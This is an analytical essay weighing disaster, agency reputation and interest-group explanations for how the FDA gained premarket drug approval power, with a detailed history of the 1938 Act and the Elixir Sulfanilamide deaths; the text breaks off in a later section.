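# Reputation versus disaster as the source of the FDA's gatekeeping power

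## The two explanations and how to tell them apart

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the US federal agency that decides which medicines companies may sell. A firm with a new drug must test it, first in the laboratory and then on people, and submit the evidence to the agency in a new drug application. Selling the drug is illegal until the FDA agrees that it is safe and works. This is an example of approval regulation, in which a firm must test a product and the regulator decides from the results whether the firm may release it. Approval regulation gives the regulator gatekeeping power, the legal and practical ability to keep a product off the market until the regulator consents.

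Few agencies have gatekeeping power. The Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter observed in a 2007 draft of *Reputation and Power* that most regulators deal with products already on sale, by seizing goods, fining companies or ordering factories to pollute less. Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, names two other American gatekeepers in *Drug Kingpin*, published in Issues in Science and Technology: the Environmental Protection Agency, which licenses pesticides, and a branch of the Department of Agriculture that oversees animal vaccines. A gatekeeper can affect an industry without formally refusing anything. Keith Whittington recounts in Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* that Genentech lost a quarter of its stock value overnight in the spring of 1987 after a suggestion that an FDA advisory panel had doubts about the biotechnology company's first major drug.

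Scholars disagree about how the FDA gained this power. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let its predecessor act against impure or mislabeled goods and little else. In 1938, months after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, Congress added the authority to judge a drug's safety before sale. In 1962, soon after news broke that the sedative thalidomide had caused birth defects abroad, Congress strengthened the agency's authority over efficacy (whether a drug does what its maker says it does). Both times a law followed a disaster, and the usual history treats the disaster as the cause. Carpenter thinks this history has the emphasis wrong. The answer matters beyond drugs because governments now run bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, and what such a body would need to become a gatekeeper depends in part on what the FDA needed.

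### The disaster explanation

The disaster explanation holds that public alarm after a deadly event makes legislators grant gatekeeping power. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), an article for physicians, gives a simple version. In its account, 105 patients died, the rules of the day did not require toxicity tests before sale, and Congress reacted with a law that required proof of safety.

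In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin (2007) describe the general theory behind such accounts as a commonplace among scholars of regulation. In the version they take from Lawrence Rothenberg, a dramatic event shows the public what can go wrong in an unregulated market, an outcry follows, and elected officials respond with regulation. Following Rothenberg, they trace the idea back at least to the postwar American scholars Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. Downs described public attention as a cycle in which alarm rises fast and then fades as people learn what a remedy would cost.

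In political science, a focusing event is a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and legislators to a problem they had neglected. A policy window is the short period in which a proposal that had no chance before can pass.

The theory is quite plausible. Legislators have little time, and a bill's opponents can usually stop it quietly. According to Whittington, drug makers and advocates of self-medication did so during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, when a bill to strengthen the 1906 law came close to passing. A hundred deaths make quiet obstruction much riskier. In the FDA's own magazine, Ballentine (1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*) similarly writes that by 1937 the parties had settled most of their arguments over the new law but Congress was stalled, and that the deaths "hastened" enactment.

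But "hastened" refers to the law's timing. If the parties had already settled most of the arguments, the deaths may have had little influence on the law's text. The same fact that supports the disaster explanation for when the law passed would then count against it as an explanation for what the law said.

The definition of a disaster is also somewhat loose. The events that Carpenter and Sin collect from the literature include both the gas leak at Bhopal in India and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the meatpacking industry. If a bestselling novel counts, a historian can find a disaster shortly before almost any law, and the theory no longer rules anything out. It is testable only if "disaster" means something narrow, such as a certain number of people killed or injured by the kind of product the law then regulates.

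### The reputation explanation

Carpenter develops his alternative at length in *Reputation and Power* (2010), whose publisher describes the agency's organizational reputation as "the primary source of its power". According to the reputation explanation, an agency gains gatekeeping power mainly through its accumulated standing and its officials' skill in using it, and disasters play a secondary role.

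Carpenter defined a reputation as any set of beliefs that an audience holds about a person or an organization, in the Pharmaceutical Executive interview *Science and Politics at the FDA* (2010). An audience is a group whose opinion of an agency affects its power, such as legislators, scientists, firms, courts or the public. Audiences can hold different beliefs about the same agency, and the FDA has made use of that. Peter Barton Hutt, once its chief counsel, liked to tell how he would introduce himself to drug manufacturers as representing "the agency that protects small children and pregnant women" and then ask if they had any questions. Melnick repeats the story with some irony in *Power to the People or to the Professionals* (2011), but it still illustrates how the agency's warm public image made it frightening to companies.

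Carpenter sorts the beliefs into four parts.

- Performative reputation concerns results, that is, whether the agency gets its decisions right. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette, in *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), that the FDA's standing with the mass public rests on a belief that it has kept people safe.
- Technical reputation concerns know-how and methods. The FDA allied itself with academic scientists to raise its own standards, and firms then had to build up their scientific staff to keep pace, as the law professor Kathleen Boozang notes in a review for Jotwell.
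- Procedural reputation concerns whether the agency follows the procedures that law and science suggest. In 2011 the Secretary of Health and Human Services overruled the FDA on over-the-counter sale of a contraceptive pill to young teenagers. The law allowed it. Carpenter nonetheless thought that it damaged the standing of the whole process, because nobody expected a politician to step in.
- Moral reputation concerns compassion and independence: whether the agency cares about the people its decisions affect, and whether industry has undue influence over it. AIDS patients in the 1980s attacked the FDA on this ground when they demanded faster access to experimental drugs.

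Carpenter distinguishes three kinds of power that reputation supports. Directive power is the ability to order a company to do something, such as submit to a factory inspection. Gatekeeping power comes from the veto over new drugs. Much of its effect is invisible, because a company that expects the FDA to turn a drug down may drop a promising compound midway through testing, and no refusal appears in the record. Conceptual power is the ability to shape the vocabulary and methods of a field. Carpenter's example is the three-phase clinical trial, which starts with a small check for harm in healthy volunteers, moves to patients with the disease, and ends with a large comparison against a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA officials established this sequence, and much of the world copied it.

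Reputation gives an agency power by influencing other people's decisions. Legislators who must delegate wide discretion prefer to give it to an agency that doctors respect. Judges with no training in pharmacology defer to an agency known for good science. Firms that expect a strict review design stricter trials. Officials can also try to influence these audiences directly through bureaucratic entrepreneurship, meaning efforts to widen their agency's authority by building alliances, drafting law and shaping public accounts of events. In the 1930s the FDA hired Ruth Lamb, a former advertising copywriter, to publicize the gaps in the 1906 law, and her work helped win over women's groups that later defended the new bill's consumer provisions, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's history *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug* (2018).

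Carpenter has described the role of disasters a little differently in different places. In the book, he gives the leading part to the agency and its allies in Congress, who shaped the public story of both crises. He disagrees with the many observers who conclude that "catastrophe itself is the mother of U.S. pharmaceutical policy", a line quoted in a former FDA employee's review of the book in Asterisk. But in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, he said that the sulfanilamide tragedy did the most to bring about premarket approval in 1938. When the conversation turned to the journalists whose exposés preceded the 1906 law, he replied that all sorts of crises happen, that the public, scientists and Congress also trusted the agency fairly well, and that "I think you need both."

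These statements are more or less compatible if a crisis plays two roles in Carpenter's account. It gives Congress the occasion to finally take up a bill, and it publicly tests the agency, which can come out looking competent or foolish. Carpenter calls FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey's refusal to let thalidomide onto the US market the most vivid event in the building of the agency's reputation. The claim is therefore weaker than "primary source" suggests, since Carpenter does not hold that reputation alone would have produced the 1938 law.

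### Organized interests

A fair test must also include a third explanation, that laws come from organized interests such as firms, professions and campaign groups lobbying for rules that suit them. The best-known version is capture theory, in which regulation ends up serving the regulated industry, typically because large firms use it to burden small competitors.

Carpenter replies that the drug industry and the American Medical Association strongly opposed many of the FDA's growing powers. Melnick agrees that Carpenter's book seriously challenges interest-group accounts. He attributes the FDA's strength to its adoption of the professional norms of clinical pharmacologists, the scientists who study how drugs act in people, and to a network of like-minded experts in universities and drug companies.

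Still, lobbying may have affected a law even if industry opposed it. Drug makers held up the bill for years, and women's groups defended parts of it. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap (2004) tested three theories of the 1906 Act against each other: that the law served the public interest, that industry captured it, and that the federal bureau manipulated information to get it passed. They found some support for all three, with producers, consumers and bureaucrats each trying to shape the law to their own benefit.

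Their third theory is bureaucratic entrepreneurship described less favorably. Miller also accepts that officials seek power but thinks they do so for bigger budgets and larger staffs, often in ways that harm patients. This disagreement about motive leaves largely intact Carpenter's causal claim that officials' own work enlarged their authority.

### Four things to explain

The question of where the FDA's power came from combines four questions: when a law passes, what it contains, which body receives the power, and how far that power reaches in practice. An explanation can be correct for one of these questions and wrong for the others.

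| | If disaster is the main cause | If reputation is the main cause | If organized interests are the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the law passes | Soon after a deadly event, often following years of stalled bills | Once the agency has allies and a draft ready, sometimes with no deadly event | When supporters outweigh opponents, or large firms stop resisting |
| What the law says | Rules aimed at the harm that has just occurred | Rules the agency already wanted, including some unrelated to the harm | Burdens and exemptions that match the lobbying |
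| Which body receives the power | No clear prediction, except that a body with a share of the blame may lose out | The body that legislators and experts already trust | The body that the strongest groups expect to influence |
| How far the power reaches | Furthest just after the event, then less as attention fades | Further as the agency's standing rises, at times beyond the letter of the statute | As far as organized groups will tolerate |

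The disaster explanation is strongest on timing, as Carpenter more or less concedes in his remark about 1938. The two explanations differ in what they predict about a law's content. A legislature that reacts to a poisoning should require tests for poison. Alarm alone cannot explain demands that officials drafted years earlier and that have nothing to do with what killed people. The 1962 law is therefore hard for the disaster explanation to account for, since thalidomide was a safety failure and the law's main novelty concerned efficacy. Old drafts do not automatically favor the agency, however, because senators and their staffs also write bills. The evidence has to show whose idea a clause was.

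The disaster explanation is weakest at explaining which body receives the power. In 1938, Congress could also have looked outside the government for expertise. The AMA had set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905 that evaluated medicines and gave a seal of approval to those it judged safe and effective, and government regulators often relied on its analysis. Horror at a poisoning does not explain why Congress would prefer the FDA to the council. Trust in the FDA might, but so might the fact that a private association cannot make selling a drug a crime. The choice of recipient is therefore strong evidence for the reputation explanation only when two public bodies could have received the power.

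Reach is the hardest of the four to measure because so much of it consists of things firms decide not to do. It is also uneven. *Pockets of weakness in strong institutions*, a study of psychiatric drugs between 1938 and 1982, examines the regulation of drugs already on the market, where the FDA was much less formidable and ran into physicians' autonomy. One overall level of esteem cannot explain why the agency was strong in controlling which drugs entered the market and weak in regulating them afterward during the same decades. The reputation explanation therefore has to be made separately for each audience, and it has to allow for the statute, which gave the FDA a veto over drugs but no comparable veto over prescriptions.

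### Necessary, sufficient, or only in combination

"Disasters caused the FDA's power" can mean several things, each refuted by different evidence. It could mean that a disaster is necessary, in which case a single agency that gained gatekeeping power without one is a counterexample. It could also mean that a disaster is sufficient, in which case every disaster of the relevant kind brings such power, and one that didn't is a counterexample. The same distinction applies to reputation. A disaster and a trusted agency may also produce the power only in combination.

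Even if, as Carpenter says, "you need both" reputation and disaster, one can still be the main cause if it is the rarer of the two. Carpenter's aside that all sorts of crises happen points toward this answer. If deadly accidents with products are common but trusted, capable agencies are rare, then the presence of a trusted agency separates the accidents that lead to a gatekeeper from those that do not, and it makes sense to call reputation the main source. Disaster should get the emphasis if trusted agencies are common and large disasters are rare. Counting how often each occurs would settle the question better than close reading of 1938 can.

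The better explanation can also differ across the four things to be explained. For example, a law might not have passed when it did without a disaster, even if the disaster had almost no influence on its contents.

### Whether the reputation explanation is circular

The most serious objection to Carpenter's account is that a historian may infer the FDA's reputation from the power it is supposed to explain. Suppose drug companies obeyed the FDA in 1970. If their obedience is the only evidence that they held the agency in awe, then saying they obeyed out of awe only restates that they obeyed. Carpenter's 2007 draft adds to this worry because it describes power and reputation as reinforcing each other, and reputation as at times becoming a form of power itself.

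The thalidomide episode shows that the problem is real. Kelsey could keep the drug off the market only because the 1938 law had given the FDA the authority to reject applications. In the most celebrated event in the making of its reputation, the agency used a gatekeeping power it had held for more than twenty years. Here power led to reputation first, and reputation may then have led to the further powers of 1962.

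To answer the objection and explain the 1938 law by reputation, one needs records from before 1938 of what influential people thought of the FDA, such as testimony at hearings, letters between legislators and firms, editorials in medical journals, and complaints in the trade press. Carpenter and Sin list such records among their archival sources, including the papers of the AMA and of Senator Royal Copeland, and transcripts of congressional hearings held between December 1933 and August 1935, two to four years before anyone died of Elixir Sulfanilamide. Budgets, the wording of early bills, and instances of firms complying with requests that the agency had no legal means to enforce can also help.

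A test of the reputation explanation must also allow for evidence against it. A highly esteemed agency that asked for a veto and did not get it would count against Carpenter, but a study that looks only at the FDA's successes would miss such a case. Researchers can observe reputation in agencies with no veto over products. *Reputation and Federal Emergency Preparedness Agencies, 1948-2003* (Roberts 2004) describes how the Federal Emergency Management Agency went from the threat of abolition to being one of the most popular bodies in the US government by anticipating what politicians and the public needed and delivering it efficiently. That popularity is clearly distinct from gatekeeping power, and the reputation explanation would be empty if the two were the same.

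### Why cases with one factor tell the most

When a disaster occurs in a respected and ambitious agency's area of responsibility and a law follows, both explanations predict the law. Such a case therefore cannot distinguish between them, at least on the question of whether power is granted at all. Both of the FDA's famous laws more or less fit this pattern, which partly explains why the dispute has lasted.

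Cases with only one factor, either a disaster or a well-regarded agency, are more useful because the two explanations predict different outcomes. If many people die and the responsible agency is weak or distrusted, the disaster explanation predicts that a regulator will still gain power, while the reputation explanation predicts a delay, a law that grants little real power, or a grant of power to some other body. If a well-regarded agency goes a decade without a disaster, only the reputation explanation gives a reason to expect its power to grow. Comparisons that hold one factor roughly constant also help distinguish the explanations. Thalidomide comes close to providing such a comparison because companies sold the same drug in several countries that regulated medicines very differently.

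Pure cases are scarce and hard to identify because the two factors are not independent. According to the *Asterisk* review, press coverage of the 1937 deaths was thin until officials drew attention to a young white girl among the victims, so the agency was partly responsible for the size of the public alarm. Because a capable agency can turn an accident into a national scandal, anyone who measures disasters by headlines will tend to find them where the regulator was already energetic. They will tend to miss disasters that occurred without a strong agency reputation, which would be the most informative cases, because a weak agency may let even a worse accident pass unnoticed. Counting the dead and injured avoids most of that bias, provided the evidence of the agency's reputation predates the event.

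## The 1938 drug law and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

### Wiley's bureau and the 1906 Act

The FDA grew out of the Bureau of Chemistry, a scientific office in the Department of Agriculture. From 1887 the bureau published studies of how manufacturers cheapened food with undisclosed ingredients. This work made it well known under its chief, the chemist Harvey Wiley. Law and Libecap write that by the mid-1890s it was clear the bureau would enforce any federal food and drug law that Congress passed. Wiley therefore stood to gain from such a law, and he campaigned for it tirelessly. He tested preservatives on department employees, who became famous as the "poison squad", and lectured regularly at women's clubs. The bureau also analyzed patent medicines, the branded remedies that companies sold directly to the public, for campaigners who wanted proof that the medicines were dangerous.

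For about fifteen years none of this produced a law. Cottonseed oil producers, whose oil went into adulterated lard, stopped a bill in the House in the early 1890s. Makers of two rival kinds of baking powder each blocked any wording that favored the other, and producers of blended whiskey fought a labeling clause aimed at them. Some state food regulators were also hostile, partly because a federal law might make them redundant and partly because they doubted Wiley's independence from certain manufacturers. The reputation explanation has trouble accounting for at least the timing of the law, since the agency was already prominent and had organized allies and bills before Congress during those years.

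Journalists broke the deadlock. In 1905 Samuel Hopkins Adams, who worked closely with Wiley, published a series in Collier's on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines. *The Jungle* followed in 1906. Law and Libecap found only one recorded Senate vote from before these exposés and one from after. In March 1903, 32 percent of the votes in their data favored taking up a bill very similar to the eventual Act, and in February 1906, 71 percent favored the Act itself. The comparison is rough because the first vote was procedural and the second was on the bill, but the swing is large.

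Law and Libecap also found little evidence that manufactured food was poisoning many people. If a disaster means a certain number of dead or injured, none preceded the 1906 Act. Reporters created the alarm using material from the bureau that wanted the law.

The Act gave the bureau no gatekeeping power. Nobody had to test a drug or tell the government about it before selling it. The Act banned interstate trade in adulterated or misbranded food and drugs (Lehnhard, 1973, *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*). The bureau examined samples of goods already in commerce, and the government could go to court to seize those that broke the law. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on false labels did not cover false promises of a cure. Congress responded in 1912 by banning such promises if they were both false and fraudulent, so prosecutors had to prove that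 the seller intended to deceive.

Before the 1938 act, it was extremely hard for the government to force a medical claim off a drug's label. Duke law professor David Cavers reports in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (1939) that the government spent ten years and $75,000 getting tuberculosis claims off the label of a single product, which had started out as a horse liniment. The earlier law also had no rule against harmful drugs. A lethal medicine was legal if it had the strength its maker claimed and its label was not false.

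The agency, which took its present name in 1930, had developed a system for certifying batches of coal-tar dyes as harmless before manufacturers put them in food. Cavers says that this system had no statutory basis and that all the interested parties benefited from it. It is evidence that the agency had standing before 1938 that did not depend on a legal veto. The FDA also set limits on the lead and arsenic residue that growers' sprays left on apples, but these were hard to enforce. In a contested case, the agency had to convince a jury that a tiny trace of poison was dangerous, and juries were difficult to convince.

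### The replacement bill, 1933 to 1937

Cavers is the best witness to what came next, but he advised the Department of Agriculture on the new bill in 1933 and 1934 and calls himself "a biased judge". In his account, Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, took the initiative after reading the popular exposés of the 1906 Act. He asked the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, whether they were right. Campbell confirmed the Act's weaknesses, and Tugwell then got President Roosevelt's permission to revise it.

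In late March 1933, a group made up mainly of FDA officials, including Campbell, and department lawyers began drafting the bill, helped by Cavers and two other outside legal experts. Most of the ideas for the law's contents came from the FDA. Tugwell took no part in the drafting, but opponents attached his name to the bill because many in Congress disliked him. Senator Royal Copeland, a physician and former health commissioner of New York City, introduced it as S. 1944 on June 12, 1933, and later admitted that he had not read all of it.

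The bill covered cosmetics and medical devices for the first time, gave federal food standards the force of law, dropped the need to prove fraud, and let the FDA regulate advertising as well as labels. Drug makers saw it as a threat to people's right to treat themselves without a doctor. Manufacturers generally complained that the Secretary of Agriculture would become a "Czar" over their industries.

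Federal law barred the FDA from spending public money to influence Congress on a pending bill. Officials got around this by assembling an exhibit of products that were impossible or very difficult to act against under the existing Act. A visiting journalist called it the Chamber of Horrors. It included Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that its maker sold to diabetics. The weed was harmless, but a diabetic who took it instead of insulin would die, and the maker had won an acquittal in court. Industry's furious attacks on the exhibit gave it much of its publicity. Ruth Lamb, the FDA's publicist, later turned the material into a book.

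The agency's supporters were a mixed group. National women's organizations kept working for the bill each time it was weakened, and Cavers thought them more realistic than other reformers. Consumers' Research, the most militant consumer group, condemned the bill as too weak and demanded Copeland's removal as chairman because he gave health talks on a radio program that advertised yeast. The American Medical Association sent no witness to the first hearings, only a written complaint about the Secretary's new powers, and its representative at the next hearings gave the bill lukewarm support. Doctors, who later became one of the FDA's most important audiences, were still of little help in 1934.

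Few other people knew that the bill existed. Newspapers and magazines got part of their income from drug advertising, and the New York Times apparently put the bill on its front page only once in five years, when it reported a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Roosevelt sent Congress one message supporting the bill and otherwise used his influence for other things.

Both chambers did pass versions, the Senate in 1935 and the House in 1936. Three disputes kept them from becoming law or weakened the text:

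- Proprietary drug companies wanted to stop the FDA from seizing the same product in many places at once, its quickest way of getting a fraudulent or dangerous remedy out of the shops. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to restrict such seizures.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulated advertising in all industries, wanted to keep food and drug advertising for itself. In June 1936 the House rejected, by 190 to 70, a compromise that would have given the FDA only advertising that affected health. The bill died with that vote.
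- Apple growers wanted judges to be able to overrule the department's scientific findings on matters such as the safe limit for arsenic.

The advertising vote bears directly on the reputation explanation because Congress could have given the power to either the FDA or the FTC. The FTC had no scientific staff comparable to the FDA's, and it had often failed to act against advertising claims that the FDA had already forced off labels. A growing number of leading advertisers had concluded that only the FDA could control the worst offenders. Congress still chose the FTC. The commission had lobbied hard and included several former congressmen, and during the debate one House member asked whether the House meant to hand enforcement to Tugwell. In the mid-1930s, the FDA's technical reputation was not enough to overcome the FTC's political connections.

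Copeland brought the bill back in January 1937, and the Senate passed it in March. By then it was so weak that Copeland himself put into the record a vigorous criticism of it by fourteen national women's organizations. The House did not act that summer or in a short special session in the autumn. Ballentine is too generous in treating most of the arguments as settled by this point, since the fights over advertising and court review went on until March and June of 1938, respectively.

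### The elixir

Sulfanilamide was one of the first drugs that reliably cured streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely for some time as tablets and powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for appearance, flavor and fragrance. It did not test the mixture on animals and apparently did not check the published research, which already included reports that diethylene glycol could damage the kidneys. In early September the company sent out 633 shipments.

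Victims typically suffered severe pain and symptoms of kidney failure for one to three weeks. Doctors had no antidote. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that 71 adults and 34 children died, the usual total of 105. Cavers, writing soon afterward, counted at least 73 deaths and perhaps more than 90, and Lehnhard gives 107.

On October 11, 1937, doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, reported the deaths to the AMA, whose laboratory identified the poison. The AMA then issued a public warning. The FDA first heard of the deaths three days later, from a physician in New York. ACSH, an American science advocacy group, explains that doctors across the country routinely asked the AMA about a drug's ill effects. This suggests that the FDA had less standing with physicians at the time than the AMA, a private association.

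The FDA then mounted an impressive search for the elixir. Massengill had already wired its salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, but had not mentioned any danger. FDA inspectors made the company send a second, blunter message. The agency then put nearly its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, with help from state and local officials. They checked order slips one by one, 20,000 in a single establishment. They traced the firm's 200 salesmen, one of whom talked only after Texas authorities jailed him. In South Carolina an inspector walked with a dead man's family to his grave, where by custom they had left his medicines, and found a bottle with an ounce of elixir still in it. Officials recovered 234 gallons and a pint of the 240 gallons Massengill had made, and the remaining amount, less than six gallons, had caused all the deaths.

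The legal basis for the recall was thin, because selling an untested poison as medicine broke no federal law. The government could seize the product only as misbranded, since "elixir" properly meant a solution in alcohol and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to take it back. A year later, TIME's *Medicine* (1938) reported that victims' families had collected more than $150,000 in civil suits, while the government could bring only minor charges under the 1906 Act.

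Campbell publicly complained of having to proceed on "a technical and trivial charge of misbranding", and he reminded people that other drugs had been killing and injuring patients for years. Dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness, and cinchophen, a common remedy for rheumatism, had destroyed people's livers. Congress had done nothing about either drug, which matters for the disaster explanation. Carpenter and Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that scholars count both sudden disasters and slowly emerging epidemics among the events that supposedly lead to regulation. Americans had examples of each in the 1930s, but only the sudden disaster led to a new law. Drug deaths alone were evidently not enough to make Congress act, even when the FDA knew about them.

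On November 16 the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture for a full account, and the House made a similar request. This let a department that wanted a new law write the official account of the deaths. Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace's report included a photograph of Joan Nidiffer, a six-year-old girl who had died after taking the elixir for a sore throat, and her mother's letter to Roosevelt. According to the Asterisk review, most of the victims were African-American men, but Wallace circulated the picture of Joan, who was white. *Drugs that will take little lives*, an article from the British medical defence organization MDDUS, describes how the report presented the deaths as avoidable and as proof that the law had to change. Reason recounts that officials also used the occasion to call for a "governmental licensing system" under which no company could distribute a new drug until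 the government had checked that it was safe.

### Whether anyone had proposed premarket review before the deaths

The report and the photograph fit Carpenter's account, in which the agency and its allies shaped the public story of the deaths. The *Asterisk* review makes the stronger claim that the FDA had been pushing for authority to approve drugs for some time before the elixir. If so, the deaths merely helped the agency get something it had already asked for.

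The bills do not support that claim. Every version before October 1937 made it an offense to sell dangerous drugs and left the government to find and prove the offense afterward.

| Bill | Date | Rule on dangerous drugs | Review before sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1944 | June 1933 | Adulterated if it "is or may be dangerous to health" when used as labeled | No |
| S. 2000 | January 1934 | The same, without "or may be" | No |
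| S. 5 | 1935, reintroduced 1937 | Extended to uses described in advertising; the Senate moved the rule to the weaker misbranding section | No |
| S. 3073 | Late 1937, after the deaths | No sale of a drug not generally recognized as safe without an official finding | Yes |
| Enacted law | June 1938 | No sale of a new drug until an application takes effect | Yes |

According to Cavers, the drafters' task was to revise the law within the FDA's existing role of detecting violations after they happened. They knew that licensing, if feasible, would protect consumers far better. But Cavers thought Congress would never have accepted it, and he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of a comprehensive system. The group was not opposed to licensing in principle. S. 1944 required no permits for drugs, but it included emergency permits for foods such as crabmeat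 and oysters, which could spread bacteria faster than inspectors could seize them.

Cavers goes further and says that the elixir might well have killed people even if Congress had already passed one of these bills. The FDA would have had a respectable reason to seize it, but only after someone had died. Ralph Smith, who ran the FDA's New Drug Branch when he wrote *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* in 1956, agrees about the early drafts. He says that the drafts merely declared an unsafe drug misbranded, and that the disaster convinced Congress that new drugs needed their own provisions.

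Cavers had a reason to understate the agency's ambitions, since its enemies accused it of wanting dictatorial power. He also left the drafting work in 1934, and FDA officials may have hoped privately for a licensing system after that. Neither point changes the wording of the bills. After the deaths, Campbell himself asked for a law requiring that medicines be safe when used as directed, which is close to what S. 1944 had proposed four years earlier. The passages of his statement that Ballentine quotes do not mention approval before sale.

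The most defensible reading is that the FDA wanted much more power over drugs before 1937, and may have wanted a veto, but neither it nor its allies had proposed a veto to Congress. The premarket clause, which made the FDA a gatekeeper, reached Congress only after the deaths and because of them. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the reputation explanation. If officials had drafted the clause in advance and waited for an opportunity, they would be responsible for the law's content and the disaster only for its timing.

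Carpenter's weaker claim still holds, because someone had to decide what the deaths were evidence of. People could have blamed a careless company, the doctors who prescribed an unfamiliar product, or the lack of warnings on the label, and each explanation would have suggested a different remedy. Officials blamed the lack of any check before sale, and Copeland soon put such a check into a bill. Cavers does not say who wrote the bill, but he records that Copeland constantly consulted the FDA about amendments.

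### The clause Congress enacted

Copeland introduced S. 3073 in the special session that autumn. As Cavers quotes it, the bill barred the sale of any drug "not generally recognized as safe" unless the company held a notice that the Secretary of Agriculture had found the drug not unsafe. Senators had spent five years fighting over seizures and advertising, but they passed this provision, which had by far the largest consequences, without debate on May 5, 1938. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky had meanwhile introduced a fuller version in the House, and the House committee added that version to S. 5.

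The enacted clause applied only to a "new drug". U.S. Congress (1938) defined this as a drug not generally recognized as safe for its labeled uses "among experts qualified by scientific training and experience". A drug that had done well in investigations but had not yet been used to a material extent or for a material time also counted as new. Drugs already sold under the 1906 Act did not count as new if their labels kept recommending the same uses. The makers of established remedies, who had led the opposition since 1933, therefore had little to fear from the clause, which may be part of why nobody fought it.

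A company with a new drug had to send the Secretary an application containing:

- full reports of its investigations into the drug's safety
- a list of the components and a statement of the composition
- a description of how it made the drug and controlled its quality
- samples, on request
- the proposed labeling.

After a hearing, the Secretary could refuse the application if the safety tests were inadequate, if the results showed the drug was unsafe or failed to show it was safe, if the manufacturing methods could not keep the product to standard, or if there was too little information to judge. A refused company could appeal to a federal district court, but the court had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. The Secretary could later suspend an application if new evidence showed the drug to be dangerous. Drugs that qualified experts used only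 for research could be exempt.

The application took effect after 60 days unless the government objected, so the company could start selling without the FDA's approval. The Secretary could extend the period to 180 days from filing when a drug needed more study. The final text was milder than Copeland's bill, whose notice of finding reads like a demand for a positive decision. But it still reversed the old position in one crucial respect, because a company that had done no tests could no longer sell the drug and wait for the government to prove it harmful.

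The clause covered only safety and did not require a company to show that a drug worked. It took effect when Roosevelt signed the Act on June 25, 1938, while most of the other provisions took effect a year later.

### How much the deaths explain

Historians at the FDA hold that the public outcry reshaped the drug provisions and "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers thought it likely throughout the campaign that Congress would pass a law of some kind. Companies that depended on consumers' good will did not want to be seen killing reform, and they knew that another campaign would follow if they did. They wanted a narrow law that the public would accept as adequate, so on this view the main contest was always over what the law would contain.

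The bills show that the historians are right about the drug provisions, but their claim about the law as a whole is weaker. The Senate had already passed the bill twice and the House once before the elixir deaths, so Lehnhard's standard version, in which Congress took no action toward a new law until then, cannot be right. Cavers also does not describe much of an outcry for the bill. He thought that only a small fraction of the public knew of the Act even after it passed, and five months later consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of the bill. People may have been horrified by the deaths without knowing that a bill was pending. Some of the pressure on Congress probably came through narrower channels, such as the department's report and the women's organizations.

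The events of spring 1938 are also hard to reconcile with the view that alarm drove Congress. In March, five months after the deaths, Congress finally gave authority over food and drug advertising to the FTC. The House committee then added a clause for the apple growers that would have let any one of more than 80 district courts block a regulation nationwide. Wallace replied that it would be better to keep the 1906 Act than to pass the bill in that form. By then the bill contained the new-drug clause, so the department that had publicized Joan Nidiffer's death was willing, or at least claimed to be willing, to give up premarket review along with the rest of the bill over a dispute about judicial review. The House sided with the growers on June 1, and the department accepted the bill only after a conference committee softened the provision ten days later.

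The deaths may still have affected the timing. The House had delayed the bill through most of 1937 but passed it within eight months of the recall, and the need to do something about new drugs gave members a reason to finish. But Cavers's judgment seems closer to the truth for the general law. Without the deaths, Congress would probably still have passed a food and drug act within a few years, one that resembled the bills of 1935 and 1937 and had no premarket review. If no general bill had been pending when the deaths occurred, Congress might have passed only a short statute on new drugs, since the Senate approved such a statute in May 1938.

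The 1938 Act's provisions came from different sources. FDA officials supplied most of them, including the food standards and the coverage of cosmetics and devices, based on their experience enforcing the previous law. Organized interests were responsible for much of what was left out, such as the control of advertising and the system of quality grades for food that publishers and national brands had defeated in 1934. The new-drug clause came from the deaths. This is the opposite of what one would expect if disasters mostly determined when laws pass and agencies mostly determined their content.

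Congress's choice of the FDA to run premarket review is weaker evidence for the role of the agency's reputation than it first appears. The recall had shown Congress that the agency was competent, and Cavers praised its "persistent and ingenious efforts". But the review clause was added to a bill revising the FDA's own statute, and no one seems to have suggested giving the power to another agency. The Public Health Service, which already licensed vaccines and serums under a separate law, was a conceivable alternative. When the FTC competed with the FDA for power over advertising, the FDA lost both before and after the recall.

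The deaths explain even less about how far the new power would reach. Congress gave the agency 60 days to object and told it to refuse drugs whose safety tests were not "adequate", but left officials to work out what "adequate" meant.

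## How the FDA's power grew between 1938 and 1961

Congress did not overhaul drug law again until 1962, yet the FDA controlled far more of the drug business in 1961 than it had in 1939. If the FDA's power came from disaster, we would expect it to have declined as people forgot the elixir. The growth was uneven, though, and the drug industry and the wording of the 1938 Act helped officials a good deal.

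### How a reviewer handled an application

The most detailed account of the routine comes from Kelsey's *Autobiographical Reflections*. She joined the FDA as a medical officer in August 1960. A company submitted a file in three parts:

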